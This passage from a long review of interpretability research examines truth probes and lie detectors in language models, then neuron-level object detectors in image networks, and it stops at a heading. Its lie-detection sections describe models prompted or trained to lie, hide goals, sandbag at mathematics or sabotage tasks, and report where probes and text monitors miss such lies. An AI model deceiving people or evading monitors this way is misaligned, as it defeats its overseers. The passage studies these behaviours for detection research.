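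The gain was smaller in a practical test. Llama 3.1 8B answered quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset and got 55.3 per cent right. A probe marked 80.3 per cent of the answers as true, and 64.1 per cent of those were right. These figures imply that the probe marked as true about 93 per cent of the right answers, but also about 65 per cent of the wrong ones.

### Plausible falsehoods and unusual wording

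Wrong answers that a model itself produces are usually harder to detect than the random substitutions in many truth datasets. Servedio and colleagues chose more plausible falsehoods by using perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)],

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For each fact, the researchers computed the perplexity of the true statement and of every false alternative. They kept the fact only if the true version ranked among the most probable tenth, as a sign that the model knew it, and then picked a false version whose perplexity was at most 10 per cent higher.

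Retraining Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on these statements raised its accuracy on Llama 2 only from 74 to 77 per cent, compared with the original 83. Most of the loss therefore came from the harder falsehoods, not from a mismatch between training and test data.

The same team tested probes on the models' own quiz answers, which is close to how people would want to use a truth probe. Probe accuracy stayed below 60 per cent, but the choice of questions made the test unusually hard. The researchers asked each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only those that a model got right about half the time. For such questions, the model may have no consistent internal representation of which answer is true, leaving the probe nothing to detect.

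Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether truth remains readable when statements look unlike a model's training data. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score could not be due to a probe's unfamiliarity with the alteration.

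Truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's unaltered statements. Adding typos, changing the punctuation or using Yoda's word order lowered the AUROC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it further, though perplexity hardly changed. The AUROC also fell on three sets of questions, and the drop was about as steep on the MMLU questions that the model normally answered correctly as on all the MMLU questions.

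Some of this decline may have little to do with truth, because the model may be unable to identify a city whose name is badly misspelt. The decline after translation is harder to explain this way, although machine translation also makes mistakes. The results also complicate the idea that truth directions improve with capability, because Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study, was the least robust.

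Negation made almost no difference to the new probes. Haller and colleagues therefore attributed the failure Levinstein and Herrmann had found to the trained probe, whereas Bao and colleagues had attributed it to the model. The two results are compatible, because the direction that separates true from false statements can differ between affirmative and negated statements.

### Different directions for different tasks

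Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case against a general truth direction in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had three models, mainly Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions from seven datasets: three of general knowledge, one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of school mathematics. Another language model marked the answers, and they trained a linear probe for each dataset to predict which answers were right.

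Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. Most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5. The directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two similar datasets, had a cosine above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these angles. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, and two random directions in this layer, which has 3,584 coordinates, would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. But the team also trained probes that could use only a few coordinates, and found further evidence of separation: for most pairs of tasks, the probes shared fewer than 15 per cent of their coordinates.

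Training on more tasks did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. The researchers also could not recover the seventh direction by combining the other six, even with the best possible weights. A classifier with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them did no better than the linear probe.

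A user could try to compensate by requiring a higher score before accepting an answer. Azizian and colleagues aimed to let through at most 30 per cent of the wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. Ordinary probes let through 34 per cent on average, but at least 69 per cent in the worst fifth of the tests. The most cautious method let through only 9 per cent on average, but it accepted only 24 per cent of the right answers.

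Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report even larger angles in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They computed separate directions for school science (the ARC dataset), MMLU biology and the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, using 50 questions for each. In two small models, the cosine between every pair of directions was between −0.15 and 0.15. The science direction did not transfer to TruthfulQA. It did transfer to related MMLU subjects, where using it to choose answers was correct 6 to 20 percentage points more often than using the model's own probabilities. The science and biology directions were nearly at right angles, so a small cosine does not reliably predict a failure to transfer.

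### Training on more than 40 datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, suspected that probes transferred poorly because their training data varied too little. A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone was 82 per cent accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but 54 per cent accurate on eight other datasets. They therefore collected 49 datasets, trained on 41 and kept those eight for testing. The eight covered closed-book questions, summaries and sentence completion, and the training data included none of these kinds of task.

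| Training data | Logistic regression (%) | Difference of means (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets, other tasks | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| The same, plus examples from the eight test datasets | 79.1 | 71.6 |

These figures are for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which averaged 64.8 per cent when asked directly whether each answer was correct. With Mistral 7B, the difference of means reached 77.1 per cent on the unfamiliar tasks. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples in each.

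GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many datasets that had no wrong options of their own, including the summaries, so the probes may have transferred partly by recognising GPT-4's writing. When its training included examples from the test datasets, logistic regression was 90 and 96 per cent accurate on the two sets of summaries, well above its accuracy on questions. But recognising GPT-4's writing cannot account for all of the transfer, because probes trained without such examples also picked out the right endings of short stories with 71 to 73 per cent accuracy, and the wrong endings came with that dataset.

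Liu and colleagues used many more datasets than Azizian and colleagues. Their probes also classified answers supplied from outside, whereas Azizian and colleagues' probes had to detect a model's own wrong answers. A model usually gives an answer because it assigns that answer a high probability, so it often treats its own errors as correct. Both groups found partial transfer, but they disagree about whether more varied data would close the remaining gap.

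Later work supports training probes on varied data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a probe trained on one of five question-answering datasets had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on the others. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-trained models with at least a billion parameters.

### The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis

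In February 2026, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides were partly right. On their account, a model has some truth directions that work almost everywhere, some that work for only one kind of material, and others in between. A probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of these, so a general direction may exist even if the probe fails on other datasets.

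They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with five kinds of statement:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical, such as simple inferences
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, about whether an action is wrong

A probe trained on any one of these kinds of statement worked well on the others. One trained on definitional statements, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

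Probes trained on the five kinds of statement, however, did little better than chance on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. One dataset contained sycophantic answers, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as the lies because they went against what the user expected. Yet a probe trained on all the data did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset.

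The labels in the role-play data are debatable. They are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0. The actual score of about 0.55 suggests that the prompt disrupted the probe's reading of literal truth without making the probe track the user's expectations.

The sycophancy result may partly come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, probes for ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.59 in the smaller model and 0.62 in the larger one.

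### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity had made truth directions look more different than they are. It weights every coordinate equally, but activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others. Their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a layer with 8,192 coordinates. A probe's weights on the remaining dimensions can be almost arbitrary without affecting its scores, but they can still largely determine the angle between its direction and another probe's.

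Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For probe directions A and B it is

(w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)].

This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose a layer has two neurons that vary independently, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 0.01. Let the probes have the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Then

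ordinary cosine = (1 − 9) / (1 + 9) = −0.8

Mahalanobis cosine = (100 − 0.09) / (100 + 0.09) ≈ 0.998.

The probes rank almost all inputs alike, even though the ordinary cosine between them is close to −1. This is because the neuron they weight differently hardly changes from input to input.

The measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This close fit results largely from how the measure works, and is little evidence of how models store truth. A probe trained on the test domain ranks its examples almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will rank them well too. If the correlation is near zero, the other probe does no better than chance, and if it is negative, the ranking is inverted. Computing the measure also requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain,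 so a user without those labels cannot use it to predict poor transfer.

For most pairs of domains, the ordinary cosine between probes was near zero, including pairs with excellent transfer. Nearly perpendicular probes therefore need not track different things, which undermines one argument for local truth directions. But the poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues measured between general knowledge and mathematics does not depend on cosines and still needs an explanation.

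### What concept erasure isolated

Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality using concept erasure, which removes the information about a concept from the activations. They trained a probe on all the domains, ablated its direction, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction was between 85 and 100 per cent accurate, depending on the domain, and the next four also worked across domains. As with Roger's twenty CCS directions, these five may represent fewer than five separate concepts.

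The team then removed the general directions, and then those that only some domains shared. Probes trained on a single domain still found directions that worked in that domain but were close to chance elsewhere. These directions are the best evidence for truly local ones, because ordinary training on one domain would have mixed them with the general directions.

In another experiment, researchers erased everything a linear probe could use to judge whether statements in one domain were true. New probes trained on the other domains remained almost perfect within their own domain, but the erased domain affected which others they transferred to and which they failed on. When the researchers estimated which domains shared directions, most of the weight went to directions shared by three to six domains, rather than to one shared by all or to directions specific to one domain. The estimate assumes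 that a probe's performance is a sum of contributions from shared directions, which is a considerable simplification. Still, it suggests a set of partly shared directions more than a single general direction with domain-specific additions.

### Why joint training can produce a general probe without a general feature

A probe that works on every domain in its training data may combine several local features. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and each registers truth in one subject only:

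| Subject | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Fiction | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) |

Training a probe on all three subjects gives the direction (1, 1, 1), which scores every true statement 1 and every false one −1, even though this network has no general truth feature. Training on geography and arithmetic alone gives (1, 1, 0), which scores every statement about fiction 0.

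Azizian and colleagues found something similar in real models. The sum of their seven separately trained directions worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. In Ying and colleagues' data, the joint probe also had to classify true statements as honest in ordinary prompts and as lies in the role-play, so its direction cannot represent literal truth.

Success on an unfamiliar domain is better evidence of a shared feature, because the probe could not have learned that domain separately. This evidence is strong for plain statements, where a probe trained on definitions works on facts and fiction. It is moderate for the unfamiliar tasks in Liu and colleagues' study, and weak for mathematics and sycophancy. It is therefore reasonable to say that a model has "a" truth direction for plain statements at a suitable layer, but nobody has shown that one direction works for everything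 people would call true.

Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses such directions by steering it, adding truth directions to its activations. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured how much this changed the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the right answer by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7 per cent. Both effects are small. The more effective domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but the wrong one more so.

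One explanation is that the general direction is only a mixture of local ones, and that the model uses only the local ones. Another is that the test favored the local directions, because all the questions were factual, as was much of the data behind those directions, whereas the general direction also reflected sycophancy. The local direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which fits the second explanation. Marks and Tegmark's direction from city statements had also changed a model's verdicts on Spanish translations, so a direction can influence a model beyond the subject that produced it. A fairer comparison would steer the model with each direction on several kinds of task, including some that can draw sycophantic answers.

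## From truth probes to lie detectors

A truth probe is meant to detect whether a statement is true, while a lie detector is meant to detect whether the speaker believes it. If a model says that Sydney is Australia's capital because it has the fact wrong, the statement is false but not a lie. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction between truthfulness and honesty in *Representation Engineering*. A truthful model avoids false statements, and an honest one asserts only what it believes, even when its beliefs are wrong.

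A lie requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. Many definitions also require an intention to mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) drops the intention and counts any statement the model believes to be false. This second definition includes an actor's knowingly false lines on stage, even though the actor isn't trying to mislead anyone. It excludes true statements that a witness chooses in order to mislead a court, which can count as strategic deception under the first.

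### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

Zou and colleagues took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and gave each one to the model twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be untruthful. The statement was the same both times, so any difference between the activations came from the instruction. They computed these differences token by token, reversed the sign of every other one, and used the top principal component as an honesty direction.

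The reversal matters because principal components measure variation around the average. Suppose a layer with two neurons gives the differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), so they vary only along the second neuron, and the method would miss the difference of 3 in the first neuron that all four share. Reversing the second and fourth gives (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1), which vary mostly along the first neuron.

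The direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions on new examples with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers built a lie detector that added up the scores from 20 middle layers at each token. In one test, a model played a student who had got a D− and could tell the teacher any grade. The detector reacted when the model claimed a B+, but also when it openly discussed which false grade would seem suspicious. Adding the direction to the activations made the model answer honestly, and subtracting it made the model lie. This is evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but a direction that represented the instruction instead of honesty would have the same effect.

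In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on a similar contrast. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the same text follows either instruction, such as "The blue whale is the". The probe never receives the last five tokens of the statement, so it cannot learn whether the statement is true. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on several tests, including one in which a model acting as a trading bot could hide insider trading from its boss.

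Flagging individual responses also requires a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose one meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, and reported that the probe caught 96 per cent of the lies in a set of role-plays. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the probe averages scores over whole responses. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of the lies.

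### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the training facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other factors explained more than 3 per cent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0 per cent.

They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive and not the content of a statement. The figures support the claim about content but not the claim about intent. Only the instruction differs within each training pair, so its wording determines what the probe learns to distinguish. That could be intent, obedience, or the role the model is playing.

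The team also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The default instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe raised this by 0.032, and using the best-matched probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108.

The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked each matched probe after seeing the results. But it probably isn't all luck. When they picked a probe using half of a dataset, it came first on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. They also generated data for each type of deception, so that they knew the type in advance. The probe for that type beat the default probe in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the three best in only 8.

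In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked about faults in the 737 MAX. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not flag the answer. They suggest that the default probe may react to a truthful answer when the role calls for a lie.

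Probes trained on the test datasets themselves had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain information that separated the two classes. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar gap in Mistral Small. At one layer, a linear probe trained on other material had an AUROC between 0.14 and 0.76 on four kinds of lie, while probes trained on each kind scored between 0.75 and 1.00. The comparison is imperfect because the probes trained on each kind of lie read the activations after a follow-up question and may have learned quirks of their datasets.

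### Asking "Did you lie?"

To train their probe, Cooney and colleagues asked models which country a famous city is in, instructing them to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. After each answer, they asked "Did you lie in the last message?" and used the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" as training data. A model answers "no" both when it was honest and when it denies a lie, so the word alone doesn't show whether it lied.

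They tested this probe and three other detectors on 31 openly available models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered general-knowledge questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for the follow-up probe and 0.84 for the honesty-contrast probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

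The harder test used 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie, each based on one of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some treated the user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. These models write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers kept only lies where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the ending of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60 per cent of such cases for one Qwen model and 78 per cent for the other.

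| Median score | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty contrast | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The last detector uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to 50 unrelated questions, not its activations. A fourth detector, a language model that read the liars' reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

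Some of the drop comes from the threshold. A detector that catches 5 per cent of lies and flags 1 per cent of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99)/2 = 0.52, however well it ranks the answers. The honesty-contrast probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, so a threshold suited to these models would have caught more lies.

To find out whether training caused the rest of the drop, the team took a Qwen model that had not been trained to lie and put the secret about the user's gender in its prompt. The follow-up probe worked well on this model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training the other models to lie made their lies harder for this probe to detect. The honesty-contrast probe stayed at 0.50, so it did poorly on this kind of lie even without the training.

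### Tests in which nobody knows what the model believes

A low score is evidence against a probe only if the test's labels are correct, and labeling a statement as a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues describe three ways a test can get this wrong.

The first is that the supposed lie may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may simply be responding to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. One way to tell is to vary the situation. A poker player stops bluffing if the opponent can see the cards, whereas a reflex continues regardless.

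The model may also be role-playing. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one prompt from the MASK benchmark as a secret service agent lying to the President, and included stage directions about the agent's posture and calm expression. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the writer of such prompts probably had, it often answered AI safety researcher. If models treat these prompts as fiction, some of the lies Ren and colleagues counted with MASK were role-play. But a model that recognises a prompt as artificial when asked may not have done so while answering it.

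Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. But after MASK prompts, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. They take this as a sign that the Qwen prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer.

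Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models that earlier researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many were based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about its own behaviour are unreliable. Even without training to conceal anything, it falsely reported having four hidden behaviours in 17.5 to 20 per cent of answers, compared with at most 2.5 per cent for two Qwen models. Labelling errors add to the problem. When a model was used to check one set of multiple-choice questions from the Liars' Bench collection, its judgements differed from 34 per cent of the labels on supposed lies and 13 per cent of those on honest answers.

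### Eight probes and a flat-earther

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoided some of this uncertainty by fixing whose beliefs count. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it agrees with the character the model is playing. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. This is a debatable use of the word, since the model may have no intention to mislead, but it gives each answer a clear label.

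The team asked three models about 100 questions for each of 15 characters, including a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. In the first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could tell them apart just by recognising the prompt. In the second, the team placed both answers after the character's prompt. In the third, telling the truth conflicted with following instructions. The team asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offered "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction.

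The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the eight earlier probes and for a new probe the team trained.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Honesty contrast (Zou) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Honesty contrast (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
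| True and false chat answers | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

These are failures of the probes, because the label of "[11]" does not depend on any theory of belief. The last column suggests that nearly all of the earlier probes had partly learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. Honest answers usually follow instructions in ordinary training data, so nothing had separated honesty from instruction-following.

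The follow-up probe's AUROC of 0.33 is harder to interpret. It would be expected if the probe followed the character's view, since a flat-earther who says the Earth is round is lying in character. But the same probe scored 0.99 on another test, in which the character privately held a false belief, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

The team trained the new probe on simple true and false statements and on questions where the prompt told the model always to give the wrong answer, so truth and obedience conflicted in part of the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the perfect score on the third test unsurprising. The result with the characters is more informative because the training data contained none of them. It shows that a linear probe can recover what the assistant would normally treat as true while the model is playing a character who disagrees.

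### Misleading with the truth

A probe that identified true statements perfectly would still miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of Mr Bronston, who was asked under oath whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts and replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. His answer was true but hid that he had also had personal accounts.

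Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one, and one that was true but misleading. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading truth 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times, but Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times. Berger then trained truth probes on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, presented either alone or as replies in a short dialogue, and applied the probes to all three kinds of answer in the same format.

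| Answers flagged (%) | Format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alone | 84 | 54 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogue | 84 | 74 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Alone | 84 | 47 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogue | 80 | 64 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | Alone | 79 | 57 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogue | 65 | 82 | 19 |

In the rows marked "alone", the probes flagged about half of the misleading truths, though a truth probe should flag none of them. "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs" is not misleading without its question. The probes may have flagged so many because the facts were obscure or the wording unusual.

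Berger took the higher rates in dialogues as a sign that those probes may partly detect deceptiveness. The probes may also have detected that the reply did not answer the question. For example, one misleading reply to a question about what hippos eat describes the prey of African predators. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. Berger supplied the answers at this stage, so the models had no intention to mislead.

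Smith and colleagues argued that a detector of known falsehoods would catch all strategic deception, but Berger rejects this claim. Their proposal partly answers the objection, because it includes asking the model further questions and testing those answers. For example, asking Bronston "Did you personally have an account?" would have forced him to either tell the truth or lie.

### Sabotage and unspoken lies

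The strongest results in favour of probes came in October 2026 from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues. They tried to detect statements that a model knows to be false, leaving aside intentions and misleading truths. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, and in most of these the text shows whether the last statement is false. In one type, an assistant gives a false answer and then replies "Yes" to "Did you answer accurately?", so the researchers could label that reply false without knowing anything else about the model.

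The researchers first tested the probes on AI agents doing computing tasks. In some runs, the prompt told the agent to do a hidden task the user had not requested. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. Among language models that monitored the agents' actions without access to their reasoning, the best scored 0.977 and 0.976. The best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than the main text monitor did, when both were set to flag 1 per cent of harmless steps.

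This task differs from judging whether a model believes what it says. The agent had been explicitly told to carry out the hidden task. The text monitors did not see that instruction, but the agent's activations could carry information from it. Detecting the instruction would not have been enough, because steps before the sabotage began counted as harmless.

In tests closer to lie detection, the researchers removed the models' reasoning and looked for lies that could not be detected from the remaining text. When models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, the probes separated truthful from false answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

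They also retested seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, together with one of their own. The probes had to separate a model's denial of its real hidden goal from its denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. These results are clearly better than the earlier median of 0.75, although the researchers kept only lies that a reader of the model's reasoning had also flagged. A simpler method, which used the model's own probabilities for the two replies to the follow-up question, did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

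Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the result on the mathematics model may be correct, because the model may not believe that it has a hidden goal until it sees itself acting on one. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. A similar difficulty arises with their own model, which they trained to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers but not to users of the free version. The probe detected its denials to business customers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997) but caught only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. Whether the denials to free users were lies depends on whether the model has one set of beliefs or a different set for each role.

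## Object detectors in image networks

Truth probes and lie detectors combine the activations of thousands of neurons. Researchers have also claimed that a single neuron can represent a concept, so that the concept can be detected just by checking whether that neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. The best-known early claims of this kind are about networks that process images.

### The face neuron and the cat neuron

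Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion weights on unlabeled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to reconstruct each frame from the network's activations, with a penalty that kept most activations small.

The team then looked for a neuron whose activation distinguished faces from other images. They ran 37,000 test images through the network, 13,026 of them faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and kept the most accurate one. The best neuron classified 81.7 per cent of the images correctly. Labelling every image "no face" would be correct for (37,000 − 13,026) / 37,000 = 64.8 per cent. They used the same test for human bodies and cat faces.

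| Accuracy (%) | Always "no" | Best neuron before training | Best simple filter | Best neuron after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 81.7 |
| Human bodies | 64.8 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 76.7 |
| Cats | 64.8 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 74.8 |

The simple filters compared each test image with a patch from a training image, and the table gives the best of 100,000.

The New York Times reported the work in June 2012 under the headline "How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000". The network actually ran on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. The cat neuron was the least accurate of the three, misclassifying about 7,160 of the 28,409 images in its test. These errors were a mixture of missed cats and false alarms. If all had been missed cats, the neuron would have missed 72 per cent of the cat images. If all had been false alarms, it would have flagged 39 per cent of the other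 images.

Le and colleagues chose each neuron and its threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy, which inflates the figures. But the same procedure on the untrained network beat guessing by only one or two points, so selection explains little of the result. A more serious problem is that the faces and cats came from different photo collections than the other images, so a neuron could have responded to differences between the collections. The test of human bodies avoided this problem because all its images came from one collection, and the best neuron still beat guessing by 12 points. When the team removed training images in which a standard program detected a face, the accuracy of the best face neuron fell to 72.5 per cent, below that of the best simple filter.

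The team also computed the image that would activate each neuron most strongly. For the face neuron, this image resembled a face, which they took to confirm that the neuron had learned the concept. The image shows what the neuron responds to most strongly, but not how many faces fail to activate it.

### Sixty images and a map of pixels

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues popularized the term "object detector" in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They studied two networks with the same design as AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. One had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 object categories, and the other into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

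For each unit, the researchers collected the 60 images that activated it most strongly and highlighted the region of each image that caused the activation. Online workers named what the regions had in common, marked the images that did not fit, and classified the concept as a colour, a texture, an object and so on. The unit's precision was the share of the 60 images that fitted. The researchers accepted a label if the precision was above 75 per cent, as it was for about 60 per cent of the units in each layer. They counted a unit as an object detector if its accepted label named an object.

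The network trained on scenes had more object detectors than the one trained on objects, although its training labels did not include objects. In its last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 that detected buildings and 6 that detected lamps. The number of units for each object type correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue to the scene (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54).

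Sixty images are a tiny part of a dataset, and the workers chose each label after looking at them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a measurement over a whole dataset. They assembled images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts. Units in convolutional layers apply the same filter at every position in an image, so each produces a map of activations that can be laid over the labels. The method marks the positions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent and computes

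IoU = pixels both marked and labelled / pixels marked or labelled or both.

The letters stand for "intersection over union". A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 pixels show a lamp and a unit is most active on 500 pixels. If 58 of those 500 show a lamp, the IoU is 58 / (500 + 1,000 − 58) = 0.04, so the unit passes although 88 per cent of its active area lies outside the lamps. However, the overlap expected by chance is only about 5 pixels, and the IoU would be only 0.5 even if all 500 active pixels showed a lamp. An IoU of 0.04 therefore shows a real association with lamps, but far from an exclusive one.

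*Network Dissection* also tested whether concepts align better with single units than with arbitrary directions. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of an AlexNet layer at random, so that each new coordinate mixed all 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could reverse it, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. This is good evidence that training had aligned concepts with individual units.

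### The Monarch butterfly unit

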